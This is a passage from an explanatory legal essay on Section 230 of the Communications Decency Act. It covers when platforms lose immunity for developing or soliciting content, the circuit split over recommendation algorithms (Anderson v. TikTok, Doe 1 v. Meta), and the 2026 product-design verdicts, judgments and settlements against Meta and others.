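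Judge Tymkovich agreed that Accusearch should lose, but called the majority's reading an "unnecessary extension" of the statute's terms. He worried that a company's protection would now depend on whether it acted in good faith, and would have held that the agency was suing over Accusearch's conduct, not over content. Hartz doubted this because Accusearch would have broken no rule if it had never published the records. Goldman, in *Roommates.com Infects the Tenth Circuit*, wasn't troubled by the result but feared that the opinion's loose language could hurt online retailers that sell other people's content.

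### Inviting gossip

TheDirty.com asked its readers to send in "dirt" about anyone. It received thousands of submissions a day, and its founder, Nik Richie, and his staff published 150 to 200 of them after deleting material such as nudity, threats and racial slurs. Richie didn't check whether the submissions were true. He usually added a one-line joke in bold type, signed "-nik."

In 2009 anonymous users posted several items about the sex life and health of Sarah Jones, a Kentucky high school teacher and Cincinnati Bengals cheerleader. She emailed Richie more than 27 times asking him to remove them, and he refused. The trial judge relied on the Tenth Circuit's phrase in holding that Section 230 did not protect Richie. According to the law firm Greenberg Glusker's *A Dirty Lawsuit*, the judge found that the site's name, Richie's selection of posts, his comments and his praise for the Dirty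 Army all "specifically encouraged" offensive content. A jury awarded Jones $338,000.

The Sixth Circuit threw out the verdict in *Jones v. Dirty World Entertainment Recordings LLC* (2014), adopting the material-contribution test and closing the gap that McKeown had noticed. According to internetcases' *Sixth Circuit holds thedirty.com entitled to Section 230 immunity*, the judges explained that a site must be responsible for what makes a post unlawful, and that doing what is necessary to display the post isn't enough. They also rejected the idea that Richie had adopted the posts by joking about them. In a passage quoted in Techdirt's *Phew*, they reasoned that commenting on another person's statement afterwards can't make that statement unlawful. Richie was the author of his own jokes, but Jones's claims were based on what the users had written.

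The judges refused to treat encouraging content as developing it, partly because of how that rule would affect other sites. The ACLU, a civil-liberties group that filed a brief in the case, had warned that it would endanger online reviews. A site that invites customers to complain about bad plumbers encourages negative statements, and some of them will be false.

Accusearch and Richie both ran businesses that solicited the content they were sued over. Readers could answer Richie's request for gossip with something true, or at least lawful, but nobody could supply the phone records Accusearch wanted without someone breaking the law or getting around it by fraud. The same distinction explains why Meta kept its protection in *Calise*. Meta had allegedly courted advertisers it knew to be unreliable, but it had asked them for advertisements, which can be honest.

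### Can a tool be neutral?

Kozinski described features like the comment box as "neutral tools," which people can use for good or bad purposes without the company pushing them toward the bad ones. An ordinary search engine is a neutral tool even when someone types in "white roommate." McKeown doubted that this distinction would hold. She pointed out that Google ranks its results and suggests searches, so it arguably does more to shape what people find than Roommates.com did by matching their stated preferences.

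Her point can be taken further. No tool is neutral in its effects, because every design makes some behavior easier or more rewarding, and the company often knows which. Rohingya refugees from Myanmar made this argument in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026), where they alleged that Facebook had helped incite genocide. They described likes, shares and comments as "social rewards." By their account, a false story about a Rohingya conspiracy would get far more response than a recipe for fish curry, so the user who posted it would post more like it.

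The Ninth Circuit ruled for Meta in April 2026. The judges held that even if the rewards encouraged people to post, "nothing about the platform's design contributed to what made those posts illegal." Facebook gave its users blank boxes and didn't suggest hateful content. The likes came from other users, and the plaintiffs hadn't plausibly alleged that the software treated anti-Rohingya posts differently from others.

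A feature can predictably lead to more unlawful posts and still be "neutral" in the legal sense, because courts ask who made the content unlawful, not who made it common. That is hard to accept when a company knows its design has this effect. But a test based on effects would remove protection from almost every popular feature, since even a like button rewards whatever people like. All three judges in the Rohingya case thought their court's precedents protect platforms too much, though they were mainly concerned with a separate dispute over whether recommending a post is publishing. Cernavskis (2026), in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, argues that courts overlook important differences among algorithms and should examine each specific tool.

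Some judges still use looser tests. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, criticizes a ruling that denies protection to anyone who "contributes to and shapes" content, a phrase that could cover minor copyediting. Authorship is also harder to determine when a company's software supplies some of the words, as a language model does. Crowell's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* reports that in *Forrest* and *Bouck*, two cases against Meta, a federal court in California treated whether the company had contributed enough to the content as a question of fact.

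In most courts, the likely results are as follows:

| What the service does | Example | Is it protected for the content? |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts a post | A blank comment box | Yes, even if it invites users to write something. |
| Formats or sorts posts | Categories on a dating site | Yes, if the categories aren't themselves unlawful. |
| Edits for length or spelling | Trimming a reader's message | Yes, if the edit has nothing to do with what makes the message unlawful. |
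| Solicits posts | A request for gossip or reviews | Usually, if people can respond lawfully. |
| Comments on a post | A joke below a user's story | Yes for the story, no for the joke. |
| Pays for unlawful material | Buying confidential phone records | No. |
| Requires unlawful answers | A compulsory menu that breaks a discrimination law | No. |
| Rewrites a post so that it becomes unlawful | Deleting "not" from a denial of theft | No. |

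## Whether recommendation algorithms are protected

Federal appeals courts disagree about whether Section 230 protects a platform's choice of which posts to show people. When Section 230 became law in 1996, people mostly found posts by opening a bulletin board and reading what was there. Platforms now use software to select many of the posts people see, and can show a harmful post to someone who never asked for it, even if the platform didn't write the post or make it unlawful.

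A recommendation algorithm ranks posts using data about the user. If 1,000 posts are available when a woman opens an app, the software scores each one, often by estimating how likely she is to watch it, like it or comment on it. The posts with the highest scores go to the top of her feed, and she will probably never scroll down to the lowest. The data vary by service. TikTok uses demographics and past activity, while the dating app Grindr matches people by how near they are to each other. People at the company decide what the score measures, but no employee picks the posts for her.

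Plaintiffs have challenged the protection for this kind of ranking under two parts of the three-part test. Some argue that recommending isn't something a publisher does, so the second part fails. Others argue that a recommendation is the platform's own message, not information supplied by someone else, so the third part fails. Platforms reply that publishing consists of choosing and arranging other people's words. They argue that a newspaper editor also decides which letter goes at the top of the page, and the letter still belongs to the reader who wrote it.

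### Hamas pages and heroin groups

*Force v. Facebook* (2019) concerned Hamas attacks on Americans in Israel. The victims and their families alleged that Facebook let Hamas keep accounts and used software that suggested Hamas content and supporters to people likely to be sympathetic. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, ruled for Facebook. The majority reasoned that anyone who arranges and distributes information brings speakers and audiences together, and that Facebook was still a publisher even if its software did this unusually well.

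Chief Judge Robert Katzmann agreed that Section 230 protected Facebook for hosting Hamas's posts, but dissented on whether it protected Facebook's suggestions of friends, groups and events. He compared Facebook to an acquaintance who reads everything an author has published, then phones the author to recommend another writer with similar interests and pass on her contact details. Katzmann thought the acquaintance might be called a matchmaker but not the publisher of the second writer's work.

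Katzmann's analogy fits friend suggestions better than it fits a feed of posts. Facebook can host someone's profile without suggesting that person as a friend, so a judge can separate the two acts. When an app plays a video at the top of a feed, showing the video and recommending it are the same act. The Supreme Court declined to hear *Force* in 2020.

The Ninth Circuit reached a similar result in *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019). Wesley Greer had asked about buying heroin on Experience Project, a site with discussion groups on many subjects. The site's software recommended groups to him and emailed him when another user answered. Greer bought heroin from that user, and the fentanyl in it killed him. His mother sued, but the court held that recommendations and notifications help other people communicate and are "not content in and of themselves."

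A later panel applied *Dyroff* in a case where a boy alleged that the app Grindr had matched him with adult men who abused him. The panel reasoned that Grindr couldn't suppress matches between adults and children without monitoring what users posted. In 2025, the Supreme Court declined to review the decision.

### Why the Supreme Court left the question open

The Supreme Court agreed to hear one case about recommendations, *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023). ISIS gunmen had killed Nohemi Gonzalez, an American student, in the Paris attacks of 2015, and her family alleged that YouTube had recommended ISIS videos to its users. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 blocked most of the family's claims. Two of the three judges on the panel later voted to rehear the case, but the full court refused, according to the order in the Ninth Circuit's *Gonzalez v. Google* (2022).

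The justices heard *Gonzalez* alongside *Twitter v. Taamneh*, which relatives of a man killed in an ISIS attack on an Istanbul nightclub had brought against Twitter, Google and Facebook. The Court decided *Taamneh* under federal antiterrorism law, not Section 230, though people sometimes cite it as a Section 230 decision. The antiterrorism law lets victims sue anyone who aids and abets an attack by knowingly giving substantial assistance. The Court held unanimously that the relatives hadn't alleged enough to show that the companies consciously took part in the nightclub attack. ISIS had used the platforms much as everyone else did, and the companies' software matched all kinds of content with users who seemed likely to be interested in it.

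The Gonzalez family's allegations were materially the same as those in *Taamneh*, so their claims would probably fail whether or not Section 230 applied. In a short unsigned opinion, the Court declined to address the statute, set aside the Ninth Circuit's judgment and sent the case back. *Force* and *Dyroff* therefore remained binding in their own circuits, though the Court had neither approved nor rejected the appeals courts' reading of Section 230.

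### Anderson v. TikTok

A year later, in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court considered whether Florida and Texas laws that limited how platforms could remove or demote users' posts violated the First Amendment. The justices returned both cases to the lower courts for more analysis, but the majority said that a platform makes "expressive choices" when it uses its own standards to decide which posts a feed displays and in what order. This looked like a victory for the platforms, because the government has only limited power to dictate anyone's expression.

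The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, used *Moody* against a platform less than two months later. TikTok's software had put a "Blackout Challenge" video on the personalized feed of Nylah Anderson, who was ten. Such videos encourage people to choke themselves until they pass out and to record it. Nylah tried it and died. The trial judge dismissed her mother's lawsuit under Section 230, and the appeals court revived it in *Tawainna Anderson v. TikTok Inc* (2024). The majority's argument has three premises:

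1. Under *Moody*, a platform that selects and arranges other people's posts is engaged in its own expression.
2. A platform's own expression is first-party speech, meaning speech by the platform itself.
3. Section 230 protects a platform only for information that someone else provides, so it doesn't protect first-party speech.

TikTok therefore has no protection for recommending the video to Nylah, but her mother still has to prove that TikTok was legally at fault.

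The first premise goes further than *Moody* did. The majority discussed feeds that apply a platform's content standards and expressly set aside feeds that respond only to how users behave. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote separately to question whether software that simply gives people whatever they seem to want expresses anything. Nylah's mother had described TikTok's feed as a message that its videos "will be interesting" to the user, which sounds more like a prediction than an editorial view. In August 2026 a federal judge in California told Meta, Google and TikTok that predictive algorithms of this sort are not protected speech, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*. TikTok's feed may well involve both prediction and editorial judgment, since the company also has rules about what it will show.

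The second premise is the weakest. *Moody* was about whether choosing content is expression, while Section 230 concerns who provided the information that the plaintiff is suing over. A feed can be the platform's expression as a collection even though every video in it comes from someone else, just as a poetry anthology can be its editor's expression even though each poem is still the poet's. Judge Ryan Nelson of the Ninth Circuit, who is sympathetic to *Anderson*, admitted in *Doe 1 v. Meta* that the two questions are distinct and that neither his court nor the Supreme Court has reconciled them.

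The third premise is hardly disputed, since the statute refers to information from "another" provider, but it is difficult to apply. If TikTok's message is only "you might like this," the message is harmless, and the danger comes from the video. Nylah's mother can answer that TikTok was careless in choosing that video for a ten-year-old, and that no user made that choice.

### If publishing is always expressive

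*Anderson*'s critics argue that the majority's reasoning would leave almost nothing of Section 230. Techdirt's *The Third Circuit's Section 230 Decision In Anderson v. TikTok* points out that the First Amendment also protects a platform's decision to host a post at all, so by the court's logic hosting would also be first-party speech, which the statute would not protect. Goldman makes the same complaint in the title of his post, *Bonkers Opinion Repeals Section 230 In the Third Circuit*. Under the three premises, even Prodigy could lose its protection for the posts it left up, because it expressed a preference for family-friendly discussion by screening its boards. Congress passed Section 230 largely to prevent that result.

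*Anderson*'s defenders can reply that hosting a video leaves people to find it, while recommending it adds a suggestion that nobody requested. The Third Circuit recognized something like this limit. The ABA Journal's *TikTok algorithm eliminates defense in suit alleging 'Blackout Challenge' led to death* reports that the court said its decision might have been different if Nylah had seen the video because she had searched for similar ones.

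That line is sensible, but it can't come from *Moody*, which treats decisions about which posts to allow as expressive, along with decisions about their order. It has to come from the meaning of "publisher" in Section 230, which Katzmann relied on in *Force*. A court could accept his argument without deciding whether a feed is anyone's speech. McBrien (2024) takes roughly this view in *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning*, written for EPIC, a privacy group. McBrien thinks the court was right to let the claims about TikTok's design proceed but that its reasoning was wrong.

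*Anderson* also exposes a tension in platforms' legal arguments. Platforms say their feeds are their own speech when a state regulates those feeds, but say the content is someone else's when an injured user sues. The Federalist Society's *Let the Algorithm Speak* says the free-speech reasoning of *Moody* can "boomerang" on platforms. The two positions are consistent if the anthology comparison is right, but judges may be reluctant to accept both.

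### Two shootings

Other courts have declined to follow the Third Circuit. In *M.P. v. Meta Platforms* (2025), the plaintiff was a daughter of Clementa Pinckney, one of nine people Dylann Roof murdered at a Black church in Charleston, South Carolina, in 2015. She alleged that Facebook's design had radicalized Roof by feeding him white-supremacist content. The Fourth Circuit ruled for Meta. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Wins Section 230 Suit Brought by Hate Crime Victim's Child* (2025) quotes Judge Barbara Keenan's explanation that the claims attacked how the algorithm "sorts, arranges, and distributes third-party content." Goldman's *Section 230 Still Works in the Fourth Circuit (For Now)* explains that the plaintiff couldn't show the algorithm was dangerous without showing that it favored one type of content over another.

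Judge Allison Jones Rushing dissented in part. Like Katzmann, she focused on suggestions to join a group, meet another user or attend an event, which she called "Facebook's own speech, for which it can be held liable." The majority replied that the plaintiff hadn't alleged that Facebook recommended any specific hate group to Roof, according to MediaPost's *Shooting Victim's Family Asks SCOTUS To Revive Claims Against Meta*. Rushing and the majority therefore disagreed partly about what the plaintiff had alleged, and a better-documented complaint might get further even in the Fourth Circuit. MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive Claims Against Meta Over South Carolina Mass Shooting* reports that the judges also found the allegations insufficient even without Section 230. The Supreme Court declined to hear the daughter's appeal on October 6, 2025, which ended the case but set no precedent.

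*Patterson v. Meta* involved similar claims in New York's state courts. In May 2022 Payton Gendron killed ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, after absorbing racist conspiracy theories online. Survivors and victims' relatives sued companies including Meta, Google, Reddit, Discord and Amazon, alleging that their products were addictive and had helped radicalize him. In July 2025 the Appellate Division, a mid-level state court, voted 3 to 2 to dismiss the lawsuits. According to Goldman's *Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Mass-Shooting*, the majority reasoned that Section 230 protected the platforms if their feeds consisted of third-party content, and that the First Amendment protected them if *Anderson* was right that the feeds were the platforms' own speech.

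The plaintiffs would have had to overcome a constitutional defense, but treating the feed as speech wouldn't by itself have ended every claim. The First Amendment doesn't protect all speech from lawsuits. A newspaper, for example, can lose a libel case over its own article.

New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, upheld the dismissals by 4 votes to 3 on November 23, 2026, but did not adopt the lower court's reading of Section 230 for the biggest companies. It rejected the claims against Meta, Google and Reddit because the shooting was not a "natural and foreseeable consequence" of how they had designed their platforms (Peltz, 2026, *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*, Associated Press). The plaintiffs had relied on the platforms' addictive features to avoid Section 230. The court upheld the dismissal of the claims against Discord, Amazon, Twitch and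 4chan under the statute because the plaintiffs had not specified those features in their complaints.

Goldman (2026), in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*, counts the votes as 3-1-3 because Judge Caitlin Halligan joined the majority but wrote her own opinion. She agreed with the dissenters that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged that the companies designed addictive products. She also noted that her court's 2011 test for Section 230, which protects "traditional editorial functions," resolves little about modern platforms. The majority limited its ruling to cases where a product allegedly harmed the shooter, who then harmed the plaintiffs. A teenager who sues over her own addiction to a feed could therefore still argue that Section 230 doesn't apply.

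One of the victims' lawyers said after the ruling that his side was assessing its legal options. The claims against Meta, Google and Reddit would be difficult to appeal to the US Supreme Court because the state court decided them under New York's law of causation.

### The judges who ruled for Meta and criticized their own precedent

In *Doe 1 v. Meta*, Rohingya refugees seeking at least $150 billion also argued that, after *Moody*, Facebook's boosting of hateful posts was Meta's own message. The Ninth Circuit followed *Dyroff* and held that matching users with content is publishing, "even when the user has not requested the content." It also found that the refugees' theory always depended on what other users had posted.

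All three judges thought this precedent too broad, but they disagreed about how to correct it. Judge Marsha Berzon, joined by Judge William Fletcher, would limit the term "publisher" to traditional activities such as deciding whether to publish, alter or withdraw content. She compared a company that recommends posts to a "direct marketer, matchmaker, or recruiter." She also endorsed *Anderson* and urged a larger panel of her court to reconsider its precedents.

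Nelson, who wrote the main opinion, said in a separate one that the court had turned Section 230 into "an all-purpose liability shield for internet platforms." But he didn't want to use this case to correct that. He thought the strongest case against protection would involve software that tailors its choices to each person, or a platform that promotes posts because it agrees with them. He considered Facebook's 2009 algorithm too primitive for that. Berzon answered that the complaint did describe personalized recommendations, and that the difference shouldn't matter.

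Her second point seems stronger if the question is what counts as publishing. An editor who moves a popular letter up the page is still editing, and tailoring the page to each reader changes that work only in degree. Nelson's distinction makes more sense under *Anderson*, where the court has to find a message from the platform, because a feed that only reflects popularity may not contain one.

Nelson also doubted that the refugees would win even if Section 230 didn't apply, because he was skeptical that Facebook is a "product" under California's product-liability law. The *Gonzalez*, *M.P.* and *Patterson* plaintiffs faced similar problems with other parts of their cases. Without Section 230 protection for recommendations, platforms would therefore lose a quick way to end such lawsuits, but they wouldn't necessarily be liable for the violence.

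Goldman (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*, objected to how the panel raised Section 230. The trial judge had dismissed the refugees' lawsuit because they filed it too late, without mentioning Section 230. But Meta had argued Section 230 in both courts, so the panel was entitled to decide the appeal on that ground.

Two of the refugees asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, and Meta opposed the request in June 2026, according to Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*. On November 3, another panel still cited *Doe 1* in *Doe v. Facebook, Inc* (2026), which suggests that the court had not granted the request by then. The panel blocked a claim that Instagram's algorithms had connected sex traffickers with vulnerable people, and rejected the argument that *Moody* had overruled *Dyroff*. The decision isn't binding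 precedent, but it shows that the concurring opinions in *Doe 1* haven't changed how the court decides cases.

A parent can therefore get past Section 230 if she sues in Philadelphia over a video that TikTok recommended to her child, but probably not if she sues in San Francisco on the same facts. Congress or the Supreme Court could resolve the conflict, and some bills would remove protection for recommendations. In a Nevada lawsuit over product design, Meta's lawyers asked the Court in August 2026 to decide what Section 230 means by treating a service as a publisher (Mosier, Burchard and colleagues, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, 2026).

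## Lawsuits over product design and the trials of 2026

The Nevada lawsuit that Meta wants the Supreme Court to review is a design claim, meaning it is based on how a company built its product rather than on any particular post. Under this theory, an app maker must take reasonable care in designing its product, just as a carmaker must, and this duty is unrelated to publishing. Lawsuits based on this theory, or on what Meta told the public about its products, led to two jury verdicts against the company in March 2026 and a settlement of about $17 billion in August.

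Product design claims are hard to frame because people open social media apps to see what others have posted. To avoid Section 230, a plaintiff has to show that the design itself caused harm, separate from any caused by the posts.

### The speed filter

In May 2017 three young men, aged 17 to 20, died in Wisconsin when their car ran off a road at more than 110 miles an hour and hit a tree. Shortly before the crash, one of them had used Snapchat's speed filter, which displayed a user's current speed on a photo or video. Snapchat also gave users trophies and other rewards without saying how to earn them, and many users believed that recording a speed over 100 miles an hour would earn one. The parents of two of the young men alleged that Snap, Snapchat's maker, knew about this belief and about earlier crashes.

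The trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230, but the Ninth Circuit revived it in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). The judges reasoned that the parents were suing Snap as the maker of a product. Snap could have removed the filter, or stopped giving out mysterious rewards, without monitoring or changing users' posts. Snap had also created the filter and the rewards itself, so no third party had supplied what allegedly caused the crash. The parents' claim would have been the same if the young men had never sent the picture to anyone.

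The court noted in a footnote that the parents could not blame Snap for showing their sons other users' pictures of dangerous driving, even if those pictures had encouraged them to speed, because such a claim would be about third-party content.

### When the danger comes from other users

Carson Bride, a 16-year-old in Oregon, died by suicide in June 2020 after receiving abusive messages through YOLO, an app that let Snapchat users send each other anonymous messages. YOLO had told users that it would ban harassers and reveal their identities. Bride's family alleged that it did neither, even after they asked for help.

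In *Estate of Bride v. Yolo Technologies* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked the claim that anonymity made the app defective. The messages had hurt Carson, and the judges thought the family was really faulting YOLO for failing to moderate them. But the court allowed the claims that YOLO had misrepresented what it would do about harassment, for much the same reason that Cecilia Barnes could sue Yahoo over its broken promise. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2025.

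The design ruling is hard to reconcile with part of *Lemmon*. YOLO could have ended anonymity without reading any messages, just as Snap could have removed its speed filter without looking at anyone's photos. The source of the danger is a better way to distinguish the cases. A filter that seems to reward speeding can get someone killed even if no other user posts anything, while an anonymous messaging app does harm only when someone sends a cruel message.

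*Doe v. Grindr* (2025), the case of the boy whom the dating app matched with adult abusers, also narrowed the scope for suing companies over their promises to users. Besides his design claims, the boy argued that Grindr had falsely said its app was designed to provide a safe and secure environment. The Ninth Circuit blocked this claim too, because it considered the statement too general to count as a promise, unlike YOLO's specific commitment to unmask and ban harassers. A company that describes its safety efforts vaguely therefore takes less legal risk than one that tells users exactly what it will do.

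### Sorting features one by one

Thousands of lawsuits over harm to young people are before one federal judge in Oakland, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. Individuals, school districts and states have sued the companies behind Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. In 2023, the companies argued that Section 230 blocked essentially all the claims, and the plaintiffs argued that it blocked none because they were suing over defective products. Gonzalez Rogers rejected both positions and considered each alleged defect separately, asking whether the company could fix it without changing what it published or how.

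Her November 2023 order included these rulings on the individual plaintiffs' design claims:

| Alleged defect | Ruling | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Weak age checks | Allowed | A company can check a user's age without altering any posts. |
| Poor parental controls | Allowed | Notifying a parent or offering a setting doesn't change what the company publishes. |
| No tools for users to limit their own time | Allowed | The user decides when to stop. |
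| Accounts that are hard to delete | Allowed | Closing an account has nothing to do with publishing other people's posts. |
| Filters that alter a user's appearance | Allowed | The company supplies the tool, as Snap did in *Lemmon*. |
| No default limits on the length of a session | Barred | The company would have to publish less. |
| A feed with no end | Barred | The company would have to change how it presents posts. |
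| Recommending children's accounts to adult strangers | Barred | Recommending accounts is publishing. |
| Algorithms that encourage compulsive use | Barred | Choosing which posts to show is publishing. |

The rulings on time limits draw a fine distinction. A plaintiff can sue a company for not offering users an optional limit, such as one that stops the app after an hour. A mandatory limit may have the same effect on a teenager's use of the app, but Section 230 protects a company's decision not to impose one, because the company would then be deciding how much to publish.

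Gonzalez Rogers still let plaintiffs argue that the companies should have warned users about known dangers, including those from features the plaintiffs couldn't challenge directly. According to the Ninth Circuit, she called this theory "novel," expressed skepticism about it and allowed it "for now." Her doubts are understandable, because if Section 230 protects an endless feed, a company that has to pay damages for not warning about it loses much of that protection. But a warning is the company's own statement, and the company can add one without changing the feed.

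### The first verdict over addiction

The first of these cases to reach a jury was in a California state court in Los Angeles, where Judge Carolyn Kuhl is overseeing many similar lawsuits. The plaintiff, identified by her initials, K.G.M., was 20. She said she had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and that her compulsive use had led to depression, anxiety and a distorted view of her body. She sued Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial.

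Kuhl did not have to follow Gonzalez Rogers, since a federal trial judge's rulings don't bind state courts. In 2023 Kuhl had dismissed the plaintiffs' product-liability claims but allowed them to sue for negligence, reasoning that the features allegedly caused harm no matter which posts a user saw. The jurors in Los Angeles could therefore consider infinite scroll, which Gonzalez Rogers had ruled out as a design defect.

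Kuhl dealt with Section 230 largely through jury instructions. She told jurors not to consider the content of the posts and videos K.G.M. had seen, because the companies weren't legally responsible for it. Meta argued that K.G.M.'s troubles came from her difficult home life. In March 2026 the jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in designing or operating their apps and had failed to warn of the dangers. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and held Meta responsible for 70 percent.

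Six million dollars is a small sum for either company, but lawyers on both sides use early trials to estimate what thousands of other claims are worth. Kuhl denied the companies' motions to overturn the verdict in June, and they appealed in July. The jury did not specify how much harm each feature had caused, so if the appeals court decides that Section 230 protects infinite scroll, it may be hard to tell whether the jury would have reached the same result without considering that feature.

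### New Mexico's two cases in one

New Mexico Attorney General Raúl Torrez sued Meta in December 2023. The New Mexico Department of Justice said in a presentation that the state targeted Meta's own conduct "in designing and maintaining its products." Judge Bryan Biedscheid split the trial into two phases.

In the first phase, a jury considered whether Meta had violated the state's Unfair Practices Act by misleading people about the risks of its platforms. Jurors had to estimate how many people under 18 used a platform but would have stayed away if Meta had properly informed them. They found 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, for a total of $375 million. The number of violations was equivalent to nearly two in five of Instagram's monthly users aged 13 to 17 in New Mexico, of whom there were about 195,000 in March 2024. This verdict is probably less vulnerable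 to a Section 230 challenge than K.G.M.'s, because Meta's statements about its own products aren't third-party content.

In the second phase, Biedscheid decided without a jury whether Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right that belongs to the general public. Meta tried to limit what he could order by comparing itself to a polluting factory. It argued that a court can make a factory stop polluting but shouldn't close it or stop it from making its product. Biedscheid accepted the comparison and used it against Meta. *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (New Mexico First Judicial District Court, 2026) treats the platforms as the factory, the posts and advertisements as its product, and psychological harm and sexual exploitation as the pollution.

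Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, of which $420 million is for treatment. The state had asked for a 15-year program, but he allowed five years and reduced the amount further because other social media companies had contributed to the harm. Lubin (2026), an expert witness at the trial, calls the decision the first finding that a social media platform caused a public nuisance in *Why New Mexico v. Meta Matters*. Meta must separately pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving Facebook users about privacy, as PBS News' *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever* (2026) reported in October.

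Biedscheid also ordered changes to Facebook and Instagram for users in New Mexico. Meta must stop recommending children's accounts to adults the children aren't connected to, and stop those adults from messaging them. It must also keep its AI chatbots from having romantic or sexual conversations with minors. *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) reports that the order also limits users under 18 to 90 hours a month, requires warnings, and makes Meta hide "like" counts on minors' accounts unless a parent decides otherwise. Meta said it would appeal. If it posts a bond, the five-year period for complying doesn't run while the appeal is pending.

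### A defense to liability but a limit on the remedy

Biedscheid dealt with Section 230 in a few paragraphs. He found no binding decision on similar facts, so he relied on *Lemmon*, the Third Circuit's decision in *Anderson*, and a 2025 ruling in which Nevada's Supreme Court let the state sue TikTok over addictive features. He concluded that New Mexico was suing over "various platform designs and features," not third-party content, and that the statute therefore didn't protect Meta.

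Hendrix (2026) reports in *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund* that the state had also asked Biedscheid to make Meta remove features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, which starts the next video without a tap. He refused because he thought it would be unfair to restrict one company while its competitors kept the same features. He added that such an order might conflict with Section 230 and the First Amendment, since both features directly affect how Meta presents content.

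These two parts of the ruling are hard to reconcile. If infinite scroll is Meta's own product design, Section 230 shouldn't prevent a judge from ordering Meta to change it. If it is a way of presenting other people's posts, the statute should also affect whether Meta is liable for using it. Biedscheid could answer that he had a separate reason for refusing, unfairness to Meta, and that he wrote only that he would be "possibly running afoul" of the statute. But Meta can still quote his doubts about the remedy when it appeals the finding of liability.

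Some of what Biedscheid did order could probably be challenged in Gonzalez Rogers's court in Oakland. She had held that plaintiffs couldn't sue over the lack of default time limits, or over recommendations of children's accounts to adult strangers. Biedscheid imposed a time limit and prohibited such recommendations. Neither judge's decision binds the other. Biedscheid also wrote that he was largely adopting Meta's own proposals in the part of his order on addiction, which makes it harder for Meta to argue that the law forbids him to require those changes.

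### Why Meta could not appeal before trial

Meta had meanwhile tried to appeal Gonzalez Rogers's rulings before the states' case went to trial in Oakland. She had refused to allow an early appeal of her 2023 order. When she later allowed most of the states' and school districts' claims to proceed, Meta appealed without asking permission. It argued that Section 230 gave it a right to avoid trial, and that such a right is useless if a company can enforce it only after the trial.

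A narrow exception to the usual rule against appeals before a final judgment covers what lawyers call "collateral orders," and a ruling has to meet three requirements to qualify. In *California v. Meta*, decided on August 10, 2026, Judge Jacqueline Nguyen of the Ninth Circuit explained why Meta's appeal failed all of them:

1. The ruling must settle the disputed question conclusively. Gonzalez Rogers had said she was willing to reconsider Section 230 later in the case.
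2. The ruling must resolve an important issue that is completely separate from the merits. A judge can't apply Section 230 without examining what each plaintiff says the company did wrong, so the two overlap.
3. The ruling must be effectively unreviewable after a final judgment. If Meta lost at trial because a judge had misread Section 230, a higher court could still overturn the judgment.

Nguyen spent most of the opinion on the third requirement. Some defendants, mainly government officials, have immunity from suit. They don't have to show that they obeyed the law, and once a trial begins they lose a protection that an appeal can't restore. A defense to liability, by contrast, is a reason why the defendant did nothing unlawful. Nguyen classified Section 230 as a defense to liability. She acknowledged that her court had sometimes called it immunity from suit, but said the court had used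 the phrase loosely and had never decided the question.

Meta's best textual argument came from subsection (e)(3), which provides that "no cause of action may be brought and no liability may be ..." under state laws inconsistent with Section 230. Meta argued that since the second phrase already protects a company from liability, the first must prevent plaintiffs from suing it at all.

Nguyen read the sentence as a preemption provision, which doesn't address whether a company can be put on trial. She suggested that the two phrases could still have different meanings, with "cause of action" covering suits for a court order and "liability" covering penalties imposed by state agencies. Or Congress might have repeated itself on purpose, to make sure it had covered everything. She found some support for her reading in the drafting history. The sentence wasn't in the original House version, and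 the negotiators who added it described their changes as "minor modifications," which would hardly describe a new right to avoid trial.

She also pointed out that Congress has used much plainer words to create immunity from suit in other laws. One antitrust law protects certain defendants from "the cost, burden, and risk of discovery and trial," and Section 230 has no similar language.

Meta's reading isn't far-fetched, because "may be brought" on its own sounds like a rule about filing lawsuits. But the sentence applies only to state laws that are inconsistent with Section 230, so it can't literally keep every such case out of court, because a judge usually can't decide whether a particular claim is inconsistent until somebody files a lawsuit.

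In *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, an article for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Cope (2026) objects that the decision matters less to Meta than to smaller services. Meta can afford to fight a case to the end. A service with less money may have to pay to defend a lawsuit that Section 230 ultimately blocks, and Cope expects such services to take down users' speech to avoid the risk.

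This is a fair description of what happens when a trial judge makes a mistake. But the ruling doesn't make it harder to win a motion to dismiss, and a judge can still permit an early appeal. Nor did it take away a right that the Ninth Circuit had previously recognized. Giving every company an automatic appeal could make plaintiffs with valid claims wait years for a trial. Meta's appeal began in 2024 and lasted until August 2026.

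### The states' settlement

Nguyen's panel also denied Meta's emergency request to postpone the trial in Oakland, because the appeal was over. Sixteen days later, on August 26, Meta settled with the states, which had accused it of hiding the harm its platforms did to young people. Meta agreed to make a payment and to add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram.

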